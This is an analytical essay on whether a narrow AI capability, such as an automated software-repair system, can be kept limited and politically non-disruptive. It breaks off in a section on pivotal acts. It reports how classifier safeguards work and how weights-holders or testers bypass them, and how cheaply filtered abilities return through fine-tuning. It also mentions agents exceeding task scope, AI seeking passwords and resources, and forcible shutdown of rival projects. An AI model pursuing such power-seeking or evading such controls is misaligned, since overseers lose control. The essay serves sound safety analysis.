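# Can a limited, non-disruptive AI capability be built and kept within political limits?

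## What is a limited AI capability, and what would make it non-disruptive?

A limited AI capability is an ability of an AI system that people keep within bounds through the system's design, control over who has access to it, or restrictions on what users may do with it. Writers on AI strategy have discussed such capabilities since the early 2010s because a useful enough one might provide much of what people want from advanced AI without a contest between states or a machine that nobody can control. Calling a capability non-disruptive adds the political claim that it does not change who can coerce, outcompete or defend against whom enough to make states alter their strategies.

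Suppose a government wants an AI only to find and repair software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in code that may let an outsider crash a program, steal data from it or take it over. Almost everyone who runs a computer would like fewer vulnerabilities, and repairing them is about as peaceful a task as anyone could give a powerful AI.

Engineers have built something close to this. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch software flaws with no human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025),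 the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

### Three kinds of limit

Limiting the repair AI could mean restricting what it can do, who may use it, or what they may use it for.

A system's design limits what it can do. DARPA's finalists were specialised, but mostly through the software that the teams wrote around general language models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Teams differed in how much they left to those models. Zhang and colleagues report that one system used them only for side jobs, such as writing starting inputs for conventional testing tools, while another had them run as much of the process as the team could give them. The systems also did slightly more than repair flaws. A patch earned three to six points, but a system could also earn one or two for an input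 that made the program misbehave, which proved that the flaw was real. Attackers often start from such an input, although it is not yet an attack.

DARPA set no limit on access. It arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software for anyone to download. This also ruled out limits on use, because the licences had to meet the Open Source Initiative's standard, which doesn't allow a licence to forbid particular purposes.

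Anthropic made nearly the opposite choices in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for its security skills, and that the same improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Nothing in the design confined the model to repair, but Anthropic limited who could use it and for what purpose. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other companies among the first users, along with more than 40 other organisations. These users were to use the model only to find and patch flaws in code they control.

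DARPA's contest showed that a specialised repair system can work, but it didn't test whether anyone can keep such a system out of hostile hands. Anthropic's release showed that a company can choose its first users, but it left open whether anyone can train a model with only the patching skill.

A political limit is a restriction on an AI's use or spread that a government, a law or an agreement sets and can enforce. Anthropic's access list was not one, because the company announced it as its own decision. A law that reserved such models for licensed defenders, backed by inspectors and penalties, would be a political limit even if the names on the list were the same.

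### Narrow systems and general ones

Narrow AI means a system trained for one kind of task, with little ability outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 participants, gives self-driving cars as its example. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, including some its makers did not aim for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 independent experts, also defines general-purpose AI by the wide variety of tasks it can perform. A narrow system can still outperform every human at its task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

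The European Union's AI Act draws a legal line between limited and general-purpose AI, and it shows where a repair AI would be hard to classify. As the European Commission quotes the Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker puts it on the market. The Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields points out that this rule is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images is not general-purpose even above the threshold, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general enough.

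A large repair model that writes code and explains its patches in English would probably meet the rule of thumb, so its makers would have to show that it can do little else. Makers of a system like DARPA's finalists could not show this about the language model inside it, even if they sold the whole system as a bug-fixer.

### A test for "disruptive"

Whether a capability is disruptive depends on the states around it, so a sensible test is whether a well-informed rival government would change its strategy on learning of the system. The government has to be well-informed because a badly informed one may overreact to an announcement or ignore a system that has made its defences ineffective. The change has to be in strategy because governments routinely respond to new technology in smaller ways, such as buying a copy or funding a study. A crash programme, a new alliance or a plan to sabotage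 the system would count.

If the repair AI is released to everyone, as DARPA released its finalists, the rival's engineers can download it the same day. The rival's spies may lose the use of a few flaws they had kept secret for themselves, but its networks gain the same protection as everyone else's, so the rival probably carries on as before.

Now suppose that one country keeps the system to itself and improves it until it closes nearly every hole in that country's networks. A rival that had relied on breaking into those networks, to gather intelligence or to hold a threat in reserve, can no longer do either, and its own networks are as exposed as ever. It has good reason to change its strategy, even though the AI has only repaired software. The two cases involve the same kind of ability and differ only in how well it works and who has it. Limiting access as a precaution can therefore make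 a capability more disruptive.

On one sceptical view, hardly any single AI system would meet this test. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of mental work), separates capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the world. Power depends on the setting in which people let a system operate. The essay argues that national leads will not last because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models, Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones when the essay was published, and the country that gains most will be the one that best spreads AI through its economy, over decades.

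The distinction between capability and power is sound, and a good reason to test for changes of strategy rather than benchmark scores. The argument from slow diffusion fits economic growth better than software security. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and woke to a complete, working exploit. Nobody had to retrain a workforce first. A six-month lead could matter a good deal for an ability that acts directly on software already in place.

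Much of the older literature set a far higher bar. It distinguished the leading project, the developer that first reaches a given capability, from later developers, the companies or states that reach it afterwards. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals if it chooses. Katja Grace (2014) sets out the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to the book. Past technology projects have typically led their followers by a few months to a few years, but if progress accelerates sharply towards the end, a follower only slightly behind at the start could be far less capable when the leader finishes.

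Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in the same guide. He argues that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technical lead is enormous. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. In the discussion below the post, he notes that this would make the team's work worth about ten trillion dollars, still a modest share of world output. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

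A capability can be disruptive without making world domination possible. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, and a government has plenty to fear from a neighbour that could never rule the world. Conversely, Grace points out that an AI could outperform all of humanity and still give no one a strategic advantage, if many parties control the copies.

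### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom also sorted advanced AIs by how they take instructions and act on them. The repair AI could be any of his four types.

- An oracle only answers questions. Given a program, it lists the flaws.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Told to repair a program, it repairs that program and stops.
- A sovereign acts on its own, possibly towards long-range goals. It would work to keep the world's software secure, indefinitely, with no further orders.
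- A tool has no goal-directed behaviour in its design. It scores possible flaws and displays the scores, much as a map program scores routes and leaves the driving to the user.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, used the example of a map program to argue that a very capable AI could stay a tool, because software that calculates the best action doesn't have to perform it. Bostrom was less sure, because a powerful enough search for good plans may behave much like an agent with goals. More recent advocates use "Tool AI" more broadly, for AI that people deliberately keep from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

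*Superintelligence 15*, in the same reading guide, summarises Bostrom's view that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in their approach to control and not in what they could ultimately do. An oracle that lists flaws also shows an attacker where to look. It isn't obvious which types are safer, because a genie is only as safe as the person commanding it. DARPA's finalists resembled small genies, since each did a job and then waited for another, but a new software release or a proposed code change set off the job and no human had a say in between.

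The guide also describes the drawbacks of human oversight. Someone has to be present to give instructions and approve them, and a machine that must stop at every decision may be too slow to compete with machines that don't have to.

### The Task AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, and others developed the genie idea into a research programme on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Their Task AGI is a generally capable AI that carries out bounded orders and then stops, instead of pursuing open-ended goals. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes the aim as an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

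The argument that this would be safer begins with the orders the AI is given. By the standard in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a goal is a proper task if there is no series of ever more laborious plans, each of which the AI would score above the last. "Repair the flaws that this set of tests exposes in this release" comes close, because extra effort gains nothing once the tests pass. "Make this software secure" fails, because the AI could always check more code or use more computers to check it. A bounded order is not enough by itself, because a process inside the AI could still be open-ended, for example if it optimizes its use of memory as far as possible.

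Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that such a system can ask its user questions before and during the work, if it recognises when an order is ambiguous. For example, it can check with the user if a patch would switch off a feature that hospitals depend on. Describing one task safely should also be easier than describing everything people value, although the page puts the improvement as only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

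A limited task may also need only limited capabilities. A sovereign AI would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas the designers of a Task AGI could in principle hold it to the level the task requires. Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI* that this is harder than it looks, because an AI's skill in one field often comes from general machinery that it also uses in other fields.

Christiano thinks that having an AI consult its user adds little safety and puts the AI at a large disadvantage. He imagines a genie that is safe as long as it consults a person, and then a copy that consults the person only occasionally and otherwise predicts the answer. The copy should fail catastrophically only if the original would, or if it predicts badly. He expects most bad predictions to do little harm, because an AI that understands people at all will not predict that they want to die. Yudkowsky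 replied that getting an AI to do a small job with few side effects is plausibly a lot easier than getting it to predict human approval reliably. They did not settle the disagreement. Whoever is right about safety, the disadvantage matters politically, because if it is large, the AI's owner will want to stop it from asking as soon as a competitor comes close.

The Task AGI also leaves its users in charge of a very capable machine, which the Arbital page acknowledges is an ongoing temptation for them. The problem is plainer to a rival government, because a Task AGI is not narrow. One that repairs software could also break into it if its owner gave the order. Bounded tasks guard against a machine that runs out of control, but they do little to reassure a government that expects to be the target of those tasks.

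### What the hope depends on

People want a limited capability for two reasons. Some want the benefits without a race. DARPA's director said when the agency announced its results that finding and fixing software flaws by hand is slow and expensive, and that too few people can do it. A machine that did this work without giving anyone a lead would be welcome nearly everywhere. Others want more time. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could start on the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Under more ambitious proposals, people would use the time to solve the harder safety problems of open-ended AI, or use the limited system itself to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, for example by stopping others from building dangerous AI.

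Either way, the hope rests on a chain of five claims:

1. Someone can build it. For the repair AI, that means a system that patches flaws well and cannot do much else, or else a general model with dependable limits on its users and uses.
2. It is useful enough. It has to fix flaws that matter, faster than attackers find new ones.
3. It does not alarm rivals. A well-informed government that learns of it leaves its strategy alone.
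4. Later developers do not undo it. The next company or state to reach the same ability does not release a version without the limits.
5. Someone can enforce the limits, against the system's own users and owner as well as against outsiders.

Fulfilling the whole hope requires all five at once, and achieving some makes others harder to achieve. For example, a repair system good enough to protect a whole country's networks would be more useful than DARPA's finalists, but also more likely to worry neighbouring countries.

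One claim can fail, however, while the others hold. Even if nobody can train a model to patch flaws but not exploit them, access rules might keep a general model at repair work for a while. Even if nobody can enforce any rules, a system may still be worth having, as DARPA judged when it gave away its finalists' systems. A repair AI can also succeed in fixing software even if it alarms a rival government.

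## Can an AI be made strong at one task and weak at others?

Engineers have already built AIs that excel at one task and are useless at nearly everything else. The best-known example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The 2021 version takes the sequence of amino acids and returns positions for the atoms. It has no ability to break into computers, so it needs no safeguards against doing so.

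### Narrow by construction

AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures, so its training data contained no English, computer code or information about how people behave. It can output only coordinates and estimates of their reliability, so it cannot give instructions or write programs. Its training objective scored it mainly on how closely its predictions matched the measured structures, so training did not push it to develop unrelated skills.

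A limit like this is hard to remove because the model has no hidden ability to unlock. Clever wording won't get AlphaFold to help with a cyberattack. Someone who wanted a hacking system would have to collect different data and train a different model, and owning AlphaFold would hardly help.

Limiting a system to one type of data can keep it out of other fields, but it doesn't separate good uses from bad ones within its own field. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a viral protein can help both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, warn that specialised biological models could help people design new pathogens.

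A software repairer is also much harder to build this way. Protein folding has a well-defined input and output and a large store of correct answers. A software flaw is often a mismatch between what a program does and what its programmer intended, so a good repairer has to infer that intention from documentation, comments and variable names. It also has to judge whether a fix will break some other program, and may need to run experiments to do so. The teams in DARPA's contest got these skills by putting general language models inside their systems. A model with these skills can also do most other work with code, including attacks.

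### Why abilities come in bundles

In 2017, well before language models could program, Yudkowsky warned that an AI's skills often share general machinery. The designers of a general AI don't write separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so they can't make it strong at one and weak at the other. Yudkowsky argues that to know which limits are feasible, designers need to understand the system's inner processes well enough to see where its abilities naturally divide. The system may have no part for "drive" or "emotion" that designers could remove to curb its ambitions. Yudkowsky mentions people who propose this, and they are probably picturing a human mind.

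The other obstacle Yudkowsky describes is that gaining power, such as more computers, more information or better skills, helps with almost any goal. AI safety writers call such intermediate aims instrumentally convergent. An AI repairing a large program, for example, could work faster with extra machines and an administrator's password. Because the same is true of many steps in many plans, designers would have to suppress throughout the system, rather than in one place, the tendency to seek power. He would prefer an AI that never searches for ways to get the password over one that finds a way and then rejects it.

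Machinery shared between tasks is a problem even in a system that only answers questions, whereas the tendency to seek power arises only in a system that makes plans. An AI could therefore have no tendency to seek power and still be able to explain how to break into a bank.

Some AI safety writers argue that developers will find general reasoners before they find narrow systems able to do advanced science. Humans can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for it, because evolution favoured broader abilities that also cover astrophysics. Training a large neural network is likewise a search that keeps whatever works. If one general mechanism can handle the thousands of small problems that make up a science, the search will probably find it before it finds thousands of separate mechanisms. These writers accept that a narrow system as good as the best human chemists could exist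 in principle, but they doubt that anyone will know how to build one before a general reasoner.

AlphaFold is evidence against a strong version of this argument, because it made a large advance on a decades-old problem in biology without general reasoning. But it could train on a database of protein structures that biologists had built up over those decades, and predicting a structure is one well-defined part of a biologist's work. The argument is about the whole job, which includes choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting unexpected results. In 2026, companies mostly offer general-purpose models for that wider job, much as one would expect if the argument is right.

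### Drexler's alternative

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought people were confusing the ability to learn with what a system has learned. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he proposed separating the two.

He imagines an AI that is good enough at AI research to improve other AIs, itself included. The usual fear is that it will go on improving while it picks up knowledge of the world and plans of its own. Drexler would have engineers give it a different job, which is to write the smallest AI that can still learn. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest full specification of something.) His notation for the step is roughly:

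Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest system that passes the tests) → distilled AI

The first entry is the AI that does the rewriting, the second is the AI it rewrites, and the third is the standard for judging the result. Candidates are tested after a period of teaching, so they have to learn well but don't need to know anything at the start.

Distilling an AI system into a smaller one should remove facts, because they take up space and can be taught later. It would remove vocabulary, for example, because no system, however intelligent, could guess the words of Chinese. The system could still learn them, just as human infants start with no language and can learn any. A specific plan for acting on the world also contains many facts, so distillation should tend to remove that too.

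Engineers would then teach copies of the distilled learner while recording and restricting the information each copy receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. One copy might learn enough aerodynamics and materials engineering to design hypersonic aircraft but learn nothing about language or politics. After each job, the engineers could restore it to an earlier saved state so it doesn't accumulate information from its tasks. They could also distil it a second time to remove its ability to learn and keep only the skill.

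Drexler acknowledges that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system might infer from what it has learned. He also notes that narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so people will want to link them together, and a system built from safe components can still be risky. His plan also requires AIs to become good at improving AI before they become dangerous agents, or at least requires that engineers can go back to a saved version that had the skill but wasn't yet dangerous. Otherwise the AI that performs the distillation might hide something in the system it produces.

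The paper is a proposal without experiments, and AI development has mostly gone another way. Drexler noted that in deep learning a compact learning procedure was already separate from the data. The procedure is still separate, but when a language model can learn a new task from three examples, it is because its training covered an enormous amount of text. The same training produced both the fast learning and the broad knowledge, and it isn't clear that anyone could now separate them.

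Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people want AI for the services it performs, such as translation or engineering design, and that a large enough collection of services could do everything people expect from a single superintelligent agent. One of these services would be developing new services. General intelligence would then belong to the whole research and development system, with people directing it, and agents would be one product among many. AI progress could still accelerate, because services can also take over tasks in AI research.

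Drexler concludes that developers can limit a service's task without limiting its knowledge. A translation system, for example, works better with broad knowledge of the world, and developers train such systems on text on all kinds of subjects but optimise them only to translate.

On this model, a repair AI could have exact knowledge of how attacks work, provided its makers trained it only to repair and gave it an interface that accepts only repair jobs. These limits may well keep the system on task, but they do less to restrain its owner, who could order an attack service from the same development system, much as the owner of a Task AGI could order an attack. Drexler's list of risks includes bad actors, disruptive applications and the use of AI services to build dangerous agents.

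### Removing an ability

Some methods of limiting a model's ability prevent the model from having it, while others only prevent people from using it. Further training, known as fine-tuning, is a rough test of which has happened. If a little fine-tuning brings the ability back, the model probably had it all along, but if the model has to be trained on the subject itself, the ability was at least partly missing. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that define the model (its weights), so anyone can fine-tune it.

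The most direct method is to filter material on a dangerous subject out of the training data before the main training run, called pretraining, so that the model never learns it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that were trained without material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering in that experiment was about ten times as robust as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

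A tenfold increase in a very small number can still leave it small. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that an attacker who already had a suitable dataset and knew how to fine-tune a model could undo the filtering in the same experiment for less than $100 of computing.

The researchers also ran their own test on protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a text model might learn by filling in missing words. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements.

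Removing viral proteins from the training data limited the models' ability to predict measurements on those proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, agreement between predictions and measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by almost the same amount, 0.232 and 0.231. A developer could therefore remove much of a model's ability in one subject without weakening it in related subjects, as a limited capability requires.

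The damage was very uneven, though. At the largest size, most of it was to performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the family that includes influenza, the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, presumably because what it had learned from other proteins carried over. A developer who filtered the data to guard against a new influenza strain would have gained almost nothing on this measure.

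Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 5,000 steps, or about 0.4 percent of the tokens in the original training. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. By the rough test above, filtering had removed something, since the model had to be trained on viral proteins to catch up. Recovery was cheap because the model had already learned a lot about proteins in general.

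Filtering out whole documents also throws away good material, because unwanted passages turn up in otherwise harmless texts. That is one reason to filter individual tokens instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model with internet access can still look up the facts that were filtered out.

Drexler's point about vocabulary suggests that filtering training data should work best for facts a model can't work out from other knowledge, such as the genetic sequence of a particular virus. But a model that understands how programs use memory can work out how an attacker might abuse a memory error. To filter out hacking, developers would probably have to filter out so much programming that the model couldn't repair software either.

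In a newer method related to filtering, developers train the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject is concentrated in a small part of its parameters, then delete those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the dangerous ability for everyone else. Companies now usually rely on access rules to keep most customers from using such an ability, and this method would build part of that limit into the model itself.

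Unlearning starts later, with a finished model, which developers train further so that it does badly on the unwanted subject. This seems closer to hiding the ability than removing it. According to the research that Maiwald and colleagues review, a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can restore the ability at negligible cost, and sometimes a cleverly written prompt is enough.

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model it released in April 2026. According to ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities during training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model's cyber skill was similar to its predecessor's, while its general ability was higher. The effort may have kept cyber skill from growing as other abilities improved. Even if so, it did this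 for only one model and did not remove the skill.

Small specialised models such as AlphaFold never acquire the other abilities, so there is nothing to remove. They take little computing to train and are easy to share, but their small size also makes them easy to alter. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, filtered models of 35 million parameters or fewer had caught up by the first check, after less than a three-hundredth of the computing that the largest model needed. A small model is also unlikely to have the broad understanding needed to repair software. It might recognise one familiar type of flaw very reliably, which would be useful, but that falls some way short of being able to look after a country's software.

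### Restraining the goal, or blocking the use

Other methods leave the AI's ability intact and change what it tries to do. With an impact penalty, designers score each possible plan by how well it does the task, minus an amount for how much it changes the rest of the world. An AI that could fix a bug by changing three lines of code or by replacing the whole operating system would change the three lines. According to Yudkowsky, a successful penalty would leave the AI with no reason to carry out larger plans.

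Impact is hard to measure. A patch to popular software may change a hundred million computers, as intended, while copying one password changes almost nothing. A usable impact penalty would have to count copying the password as the larger impact, so it would have to reflect fairly accurately what people care about.

Mild optimisation has the AI look for a plan that is good enough instead of the best plan it can find. One version, quantilization, begins with the range of plans that ordinary engineers might produce. The AI ranks these plans and picks one at random from the best 1 percent. Any outcome is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the AI picked at random from the whole range. If one in a million of these plans leads to disaster, the AI's choice has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

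The guarantee depends on the AI never going beyond what ordinary engineers might have produced. That limit suits software repair, which mainly needs more of the work that human experts already do. But people want a very capable machine mostly for problems that no ordinary plan solves, so the limit fits the more ambitious uses of a limited AI much less well.

Impact penalties and mild optimisation, like the Task AGI's bounded orders, guard against an AI that overdoes its job but not against a hostile owner, who could also use the weights to retrain the system for a different objective.

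In practice, companies rely mostly on training the model to refuse certain requests and on separate programs, called classifiers, that detect requests it should not have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July, describes a two-stage check. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps determine whether to block it.

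In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and a new version of Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two are the same model with different safeguards. If a Fable user asks about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, an older model answers instead. The product customers use lacks cyber capabilities, as the headline says, but the model behind its classifiers still has them.

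Developers can at least draw this kind of limit quite precisely. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the classifiers let users look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that programmers write and edit. They block requests to write exploits and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want. This comes fairly close to the repair-only AI, but the company does it by limiting how people use the model.

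The limits set by classifiers and refusal training last only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who obtained the weights could leave out the classifiers and undo the refusal training with a little fine-tuning. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that outside testers have also bypassed a company's safeguards from the user's side. Anthropic's monitoring has caught agents exceeding the scope of their tasks.

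### Hacking skill as a by-product

To keep an ability out of a model, developers have to know which part of the training produces it. Hacking skill seems to come from training they can't do without. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month before they wrote this, Anthropic had described an earlier model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That is very nearly the profile a repair AI should have, and the next major model lacked it, although nobody had set out to change it.

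Opus 5 offers a cleaner test, because Anthropic says it deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When asked for working exploits of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. This suggests that hacking skill does not come mainly from practice at hacking, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in capability.

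Results are somewhat more encouraging in a different test, in which models have to find flaws in open-source software without hints and then exploit them. Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4 percent of the targets, almost exactly the rate of Mythos 5, but it completely took over only 4 programs, against 13 for Mythos 5. So a model can, to some extent, be strong at finding flaws and weaker at exploiting them. But the difference is one of degree, and the UK's AI Security Institute saw little sign of it when both models attacked simulated company networks with weak security.

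The Decoder reports that the institute again concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes from general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming, after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. The two companies train their models separately and had reached a similar level within weeks of each other.

In *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) doubts that the model's hacking ability was a by-product. He suspects that Anthropic trained the model on hacking tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked. If he is right, developers have more control than they admit, and they could limit the ability by leaving hacking tasks out of training.

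Outsiders can't settle this, because the companies don't publish their training data. "Not explicitly trained" is also a loose description, since even ordinary debugging includes making a faulty program crash on purpose, as an attacker would. But Millidge's account of Mythos doesn't explain Opus 5, unless Anthropic's description of its training is wrong. Probably, deliberate practice makes a model better at exploits, but general progress produces most of that ability without it. If so, leaving out the practice would delay the ability by perhaps one generation of models.

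### From tools to agents

A developer who accepts that a useful AI will know dangerous things might limit what it does instead. The AI could be a tool that analyses and recommends, while people take all the actions. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such a limit is unstable, both for economic reasons and because tools will be less intelligent than agents.

The economic argument depends on speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. A competitor who drops the approval does not have this limit. Gwern's examples include contests in which people play chess with the help of programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He also argues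 that customers have always wanted results rather than advice. For example, a list of good routes is a substitute for arriving at their destination.

Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except give answers, so it can match any tool, and it can do better where action helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. Gwern then lists ways that choosing helps a system think and learn. It can decide which part of an image to examine closely, which examples to study next or which experiment to run.

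The list ranges from a network giving more weight to one corner of an image to a system deciding which experiments to run on live computer networks. The first is a choice only in a technical sense and raises no concern about the system's goals, but the second does. Gwern argues persuasively that purely passive systems perform worse, but a system could get many of the gains he describes without ever acting outside its own computation.

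*Tools want to become agents* describes another problem. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan has to let it consider every available resource, including the AI itself, which is one of the most effective. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act on its own. The user can decline, but will know that the alternatives are worse.

One reply is that a modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training on a fixed body of data, without taking any actions. On this view, the model produced by this expensive training can remain a tool, and agents will be fairly small additions to it for the jobs that need them. This describes well how companies built many of their systems, but it is less reassuring about control because small additions are easy to make.

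Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents either. In a later remark quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. A government that takes six months to choose a defence policy, for example, gains almost nothing if AI saves the minister an afternoon. He also argues that people can guide and monitor fast AI research from outside its inner loop.

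The same arithmetic shows why that reply could weaken with time. Suppose human review takes 1 percent of the time in a process and the AI's work takes the rest. Hardly anyone would remove the reviewer to save 1 percent. If the AI then becomes 100 times faster, the same review takes up half of the total and becomes the main source of delay. Slow political decisions may stay with people for a long while, but software repair won't. A patch is most useful in the hours before an attacker finds the flaw, and DARPA's finalists already worked without human approval.

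The market has moved as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and customers want it. A customer quoted in Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 5 put the model in charge of a set of development machines for a weekend, and the model consulted the customer only when something needed judgement.

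An agent can still be narrow. A system that patches one company's code all night without human involvement may have no other skills, so pressure to build agents needn't make AI more general. But an agent that works alone will run into obstacles its makers didn't foresee, and it needs general skills to get past them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it couldn't view directly. It wrote its own image-analysis software and extracted the shapes from the raw pixels to finish the job. A system trained only to rebuild machine parts would have had to stop and ask for help.

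## Could a limited AI achieve anything decisive without upsetting the political order?

A repair AI that works through the night can make one company's software safer. It can't stop a different company from building an AI that nobody can control, and many people who write about limited AI want it to do something of that kind. Their difficulty is that an AI too weak to change the world leaves others free to build dangerous ones, while an AI strong enough to stop them is disruptive by definition. Set out as an argument, it runs:

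1. Unless someone stops them, later developers will build AI that can kill or disempower humanity.
2. Only one company or state, acting decisively with its own AI, can stop them in time.
3. An AI weak enough to be safe because of its weakness cannot do this.
4. An AI strong enough to do it also lets its owner coerce other states.
5. An AI that lets its owner coerce other states is disruptive.

If all five premises hold, no limited AI can both remove the danger and leave the balance of power unchanged. The fifth is true by definition, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny one of the other four. Many people reject the first because they don't expect AI to become so dangerous, but most writers who have worked on the problem think it could.

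### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at first called an event "pivotal" if it would make a large difference, good or bad, a billion years later. An AI exterminating humanity counted. This left them without a short name for the good events, so by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for those.

The definition of "pivotal" is deliberately strict because people can connect almost any project to AI safety. A study of how robot lorries affect drivers' jobs isn't pivotal just because it might lead to better economic policy, which might improve relations between countries, which might make an arms race less likely. An AI that can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose in advance doesn't qualify either. It might be very safe and very good for mathematics, but nobody has explained how the proofs would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

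One example that qualifies is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher could do about 27 years of thinking in a day. They might still fail to make advanced AI safe, but they would have far more time to work on it than everyone else.

The meaning of "pivotal act" changed in later debates. Some people use it for anything that delays dangerous AI by a few years, though the term's defenders reply that a delay is pivotal only if someone has a plan for using the time. Others use it for one specific act, an AI company using its AI to shut down every other advanced AI project by force, and much of the argument about pivotal acts is about this one.

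### Yudkowsky's case against weak acts

In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued that nobody has found a "pivotal weak act" because there are none. Such an act would need an AI weak enough to be harmless, yet able to stop every other developer from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people can't already do without the AI.

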